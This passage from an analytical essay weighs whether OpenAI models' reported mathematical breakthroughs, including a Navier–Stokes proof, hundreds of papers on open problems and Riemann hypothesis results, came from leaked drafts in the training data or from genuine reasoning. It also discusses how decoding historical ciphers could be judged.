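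The proof's use of a smooth force is weaker evidence that the drafts influenced it than it sounds, though it was Buckmaster's main reason for suspicion. He says that hardly anyone else was trying to win the prize this way, and that a model wouldn't choose the approach within days from the problem statement alone. But the official statement has four versions, two of which ask for a breakdown and allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it assigned all four to different groups of agents. Some agents were therefore bound to try a smooth force, and they could also read the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If the successful proof had a 90% chance of taking this route with the drafts in the training data and a 60% chance without them, the route would multiply the odds in favor of influence by only 1.5. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give a similar result.

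OpenAI's reply also has a weak point. OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly and points out that its Euler result has no outside force, which is good evidence for the Euler proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Euler proof used completely different means from the pair's, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, but that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Both teams built on the same published work, so some similarity would be expected either way.

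A better test would be to look for details that were in the drafts but not in any published paper, such as an unusual lemma, an odd choice of constants or a mistake. A detail like this revealed contamination on SWE-bench, when GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that wasn't in the task. Mathematicians can now compare the two proofs, but they would also need the drafts, because a detail that Alpöge and Buckmaster never typed into Codex couldn't have leaked from it.

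The rumor helped, as OpenAI admits, because it led the company to think that large prize problems might be within reach of current models. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumor of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents on the software and find it. A rumor like that changes which problems people spend millions of dollars on, but it doesn't give the agents a proof.

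#### Retraining or reading the logs

Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI but was not on the team that produced the proof, defended the company in an online discussion, giving his own understanding and not an official statement. (His username matches that of TedSanders on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose profile lists him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff.) He argued that nobody could feasibly prove that the drafts made no difference, and that by the same standard OpenAI couldn't prove that the phase of the moon made no difference. He said OpenAI would have to find the pair's data among the de-identified data, train several very expensive models with and without it, and have each model attempt Navier–Stokes often enough for the results to be statistically meaningful.

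He is right about the cost, a familiar problem with retraining the largest models. But the comparison with the moon is poor, because a model that trains on a mathematical argument may well learn it. Others replied that OpenAI didn't need to retrain anything. It could check whether the accounts allowed training and whether data from them had entered any training run. If the answer to either question was no, the drafts could not have influenced the model by that route.

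According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and people with personal accounts can opt out. Sanders said that if the pair had opted out, OpenAI had definitely not trained on their chats. Neither side said in its opening statement whether the pair had opted out.

If they had not, the search would be harder, because nobody can look up de-identified conversations by account. Alpöge and Buckmaster could instead give OpenAI the text of their drafts to search for in its training data. Even a search by meaning could miss conversations that a model had turned into new practice problems, and a match would show only that the model had the chance to learn from the draft.

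Sanders gave several reasons to doubt that the drafts mattered. The most persuasive is that the new model was also solving many other open problems. If a model regularly solves problems for which it had no drafts, there is less reason to think it needed drafts to solve this one.

OpenAI's later statements in September did not settle the matter. Once the company could see the pair's work, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Bubeck said OpenAI had not prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs, which leaves open whether it trained on them. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, confirmed that OpenAI uses de-identified data and user feedback to improve ChatGPT and Codex in general, and said every company of this kind does the same.

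Thom has a similar complaint about the proof on groups. Notebookcheck reports that, in hindsight, he considers OpenAI's answer about his chats dishonest because it dealt only with direct access to them. He had turned off training on his data on June 29, but that doesn't cover earlier conversations. He was also surprised that Astra chose the approach he had taken with his colleague Kun when most researchers preferred methods based on quantum games. He doesn't claim to have proof. His approach was in print, and since a model can try an approach for a few dollars, there is little reason to expect it to keep to the methods most researchers prefer.

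How strongly a match between two results suggests a common source depends on the field. A proof can take many forms, so two proofs that share an odd detail probably come from the same source. A match in biology would be weaker evidence. Suppose some agents searched public DNA databases and found a new enzyme system, and a laboratory that had shared unpublished work with the same model said it had found the system first. The system would already have been in the databases, so two teams searching them for the same kind of thing could easily both find it.

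### Complaints about credit and style

Some of the anger in these disputes had other causes. OpenAI's August announcement said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. The company corrected this after mathematicians objected. Fournier-Facio thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians tried to cite their predecessors properly, and he blames the publicity around the paper. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge from authorship because he works for a competitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied this and apologized for one remark.

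These are complaints about how people behaved. A mathematician who uses someone's lemma without citing it deserves the same criticism, but colleagues wouldn't conclude that he can't prove theorems. If Astra's paper had cited Miller, the charge of plagiarism would disappear, but the evidence about Astra's ability would not change.

Many mathematicians also dislike the proofs. Abouzaid said the correct solutions he had seen from AI had the flavor of nineteenth-century mathematics. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and described one of the pair's own three papers as AI slop. A proof that nobody can follow is less useful to mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true and where else the idea might apply. But an ugly proof is slight evidence that the model didn't recall it, since a proof copied from a good paper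 would probably be easier to read.

### Hundreds of problems at once

A single proof may have an unusual history, but on October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers solve 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. Of the 372 problems, 42% have a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which is normal in advanced mathematics.

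The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% and completely solved about 6%. OpenAI published nothing from the rest. That low rate matters for judging the model's reliability, but it doesn't make the successes easier to explain by recall. Lucky guessing is also very unlikely to produce a long proof that a computer accepts, though it can produce a correct number.

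Unpublished drafts can't explain results on this scale. Hundreds of mathematicians would have had to come close to solving their problems at about the same time, put the work into ChatGPT and tell nobody else. This could have happened in a few cases, but outsiders would struggle to tell which, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The results also took far less computing than Navier–Stokes. The typical one took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at 1 to 20 million tokens, and Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many.

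#### Were they neglected problems?

A defender of the same-task version could say that many problems stay open because nobody has spent a week on them. A model with a lot of practice in routine proofs could then solve hundreds without any new ideas. If that is right, the successes should be mostly on obscure problems.

The results show the opposite. The solved problems include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. The model had some success with 18% of the list if it attempted all 500, and with a higher share if it attempted fewer, compared with about 8% of the other 3,500. The comparison isn't perfect, because AI systems drew up the list. They may rate a problem as important when a lot has been published on it, which would also give a model more to build on, but mathematicians don't neglect famous problems.

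Only 78 of the 372 results are *counterexamples*, single cases that prove a general claim false. A model could find a counterexample by trying an enormous number of cases, but most of the other results are general proofs, which it can't find that way.

The most famous result concerns the *Riemann hypothesis*, a conjecture from 1859 about the points where the zeta function equals zero. The points that determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced lie in a strip where a coordinate called the real part runs from 0 to 1. The hypothesis says they are all on the center line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded them only from a thin sliver that narrows farther up the strip. The October proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry none lies below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. It also implies that the usual formula for the number of primes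 below *x* is wrong by at most about *x*<sup>7/8</sup>.

The 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it also proves a new result about sieves, which are tools for counting primes. Number theorists knew the existing methods too, which matters because a critic could quote that description as an admission that the model only combined what it had read. The mathematician Frank Calegari called the paper's main result a strong intermediate one that no one had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. The proof took longer than the standard three hours, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much longer.

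#### Ingredients that the models made

Another of the October proofs is a problem for the ingredients version itself. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They didn't know whether the same was true for fractions. The usual plan was to describe the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. The model proved without using that plan that no such program exists for fractions. Its proof also depends on two other new theorems from the same release.

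Those two theorems were not in the training data in any citable form. At least four other papers in the release also build on the result about the zeta function. A critic can trace each new theorem back through older ones to published work, as with any human proof. The further back the critic has to go, the more work the model did to get from the published ideas to the final theorem.

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. People had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so a forgotten one in an old journal is about as unlikely as for any problem. No known earlier proof supports the near-duplicate version of the objection. The same-method version would require an older theorem whose method of proof also works here, and a great many experts would have had to miss the connection. A critic could fairly count the October paper among the ingredients,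 since it was public by November, but that paper was also the work of a model.

Someone who still says "it was in the training data" about this proof can only mean that the data contained its techniques or earlier ones they grew out of. That is very likely true, but it is compatible with AI solving problems that every human expert had failed to solve. A critic might still deny that models can invent a new field of mathematics or tell which questions are worth asking. Those are separate claims that deserve testing, but searching the training data for old techniques won't settle them.

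The 4,000 attempts would be ideal for the blind test of borrowed ideas, but OpenAI would have to publish the list of failures along with the list of successes.

### Letters that nobody could read

Old ciphers are another kind of unsolved problem. Suppose a model decodes a letter to a French general that historians have never been able to read.

A decoded message is easier to judge than a proof, because a wrong key almost always produces nonsense. A simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, or about 2<sup>88</sup>. Ordinary English is so predictable that each letter of the coded text rules out about eight in nine of the remaining wrong keys. After some 28 letters, normally only one key gives readable English. Ciphers that replace whole syllables or words have many more possible keys, so it takes a longer text to single out the right one. If a long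 message decodes into sensible French with the right names and dates, the key is almost certainly correct.

The exact-copy version of the objection could still be true of a particular letter. The general who received it had to read it, so a clerk may have written out the plain text, and that copy may have survived in an archive or a printed edition of his correspondence. Historians could search for such a copy once they knew what the letter said. But if models solved dozens of such ciphers, the critic would have to suppose that the models had trained on dozens of decoded copies that the people who spent years on those ciphers never found.

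The ingredients version of the objection would certainly be true, since a large language model is trained on a great deal of French and could have learned from many books how to break ciphers. But the same books were available to the people who had tried and failed to read the letter.
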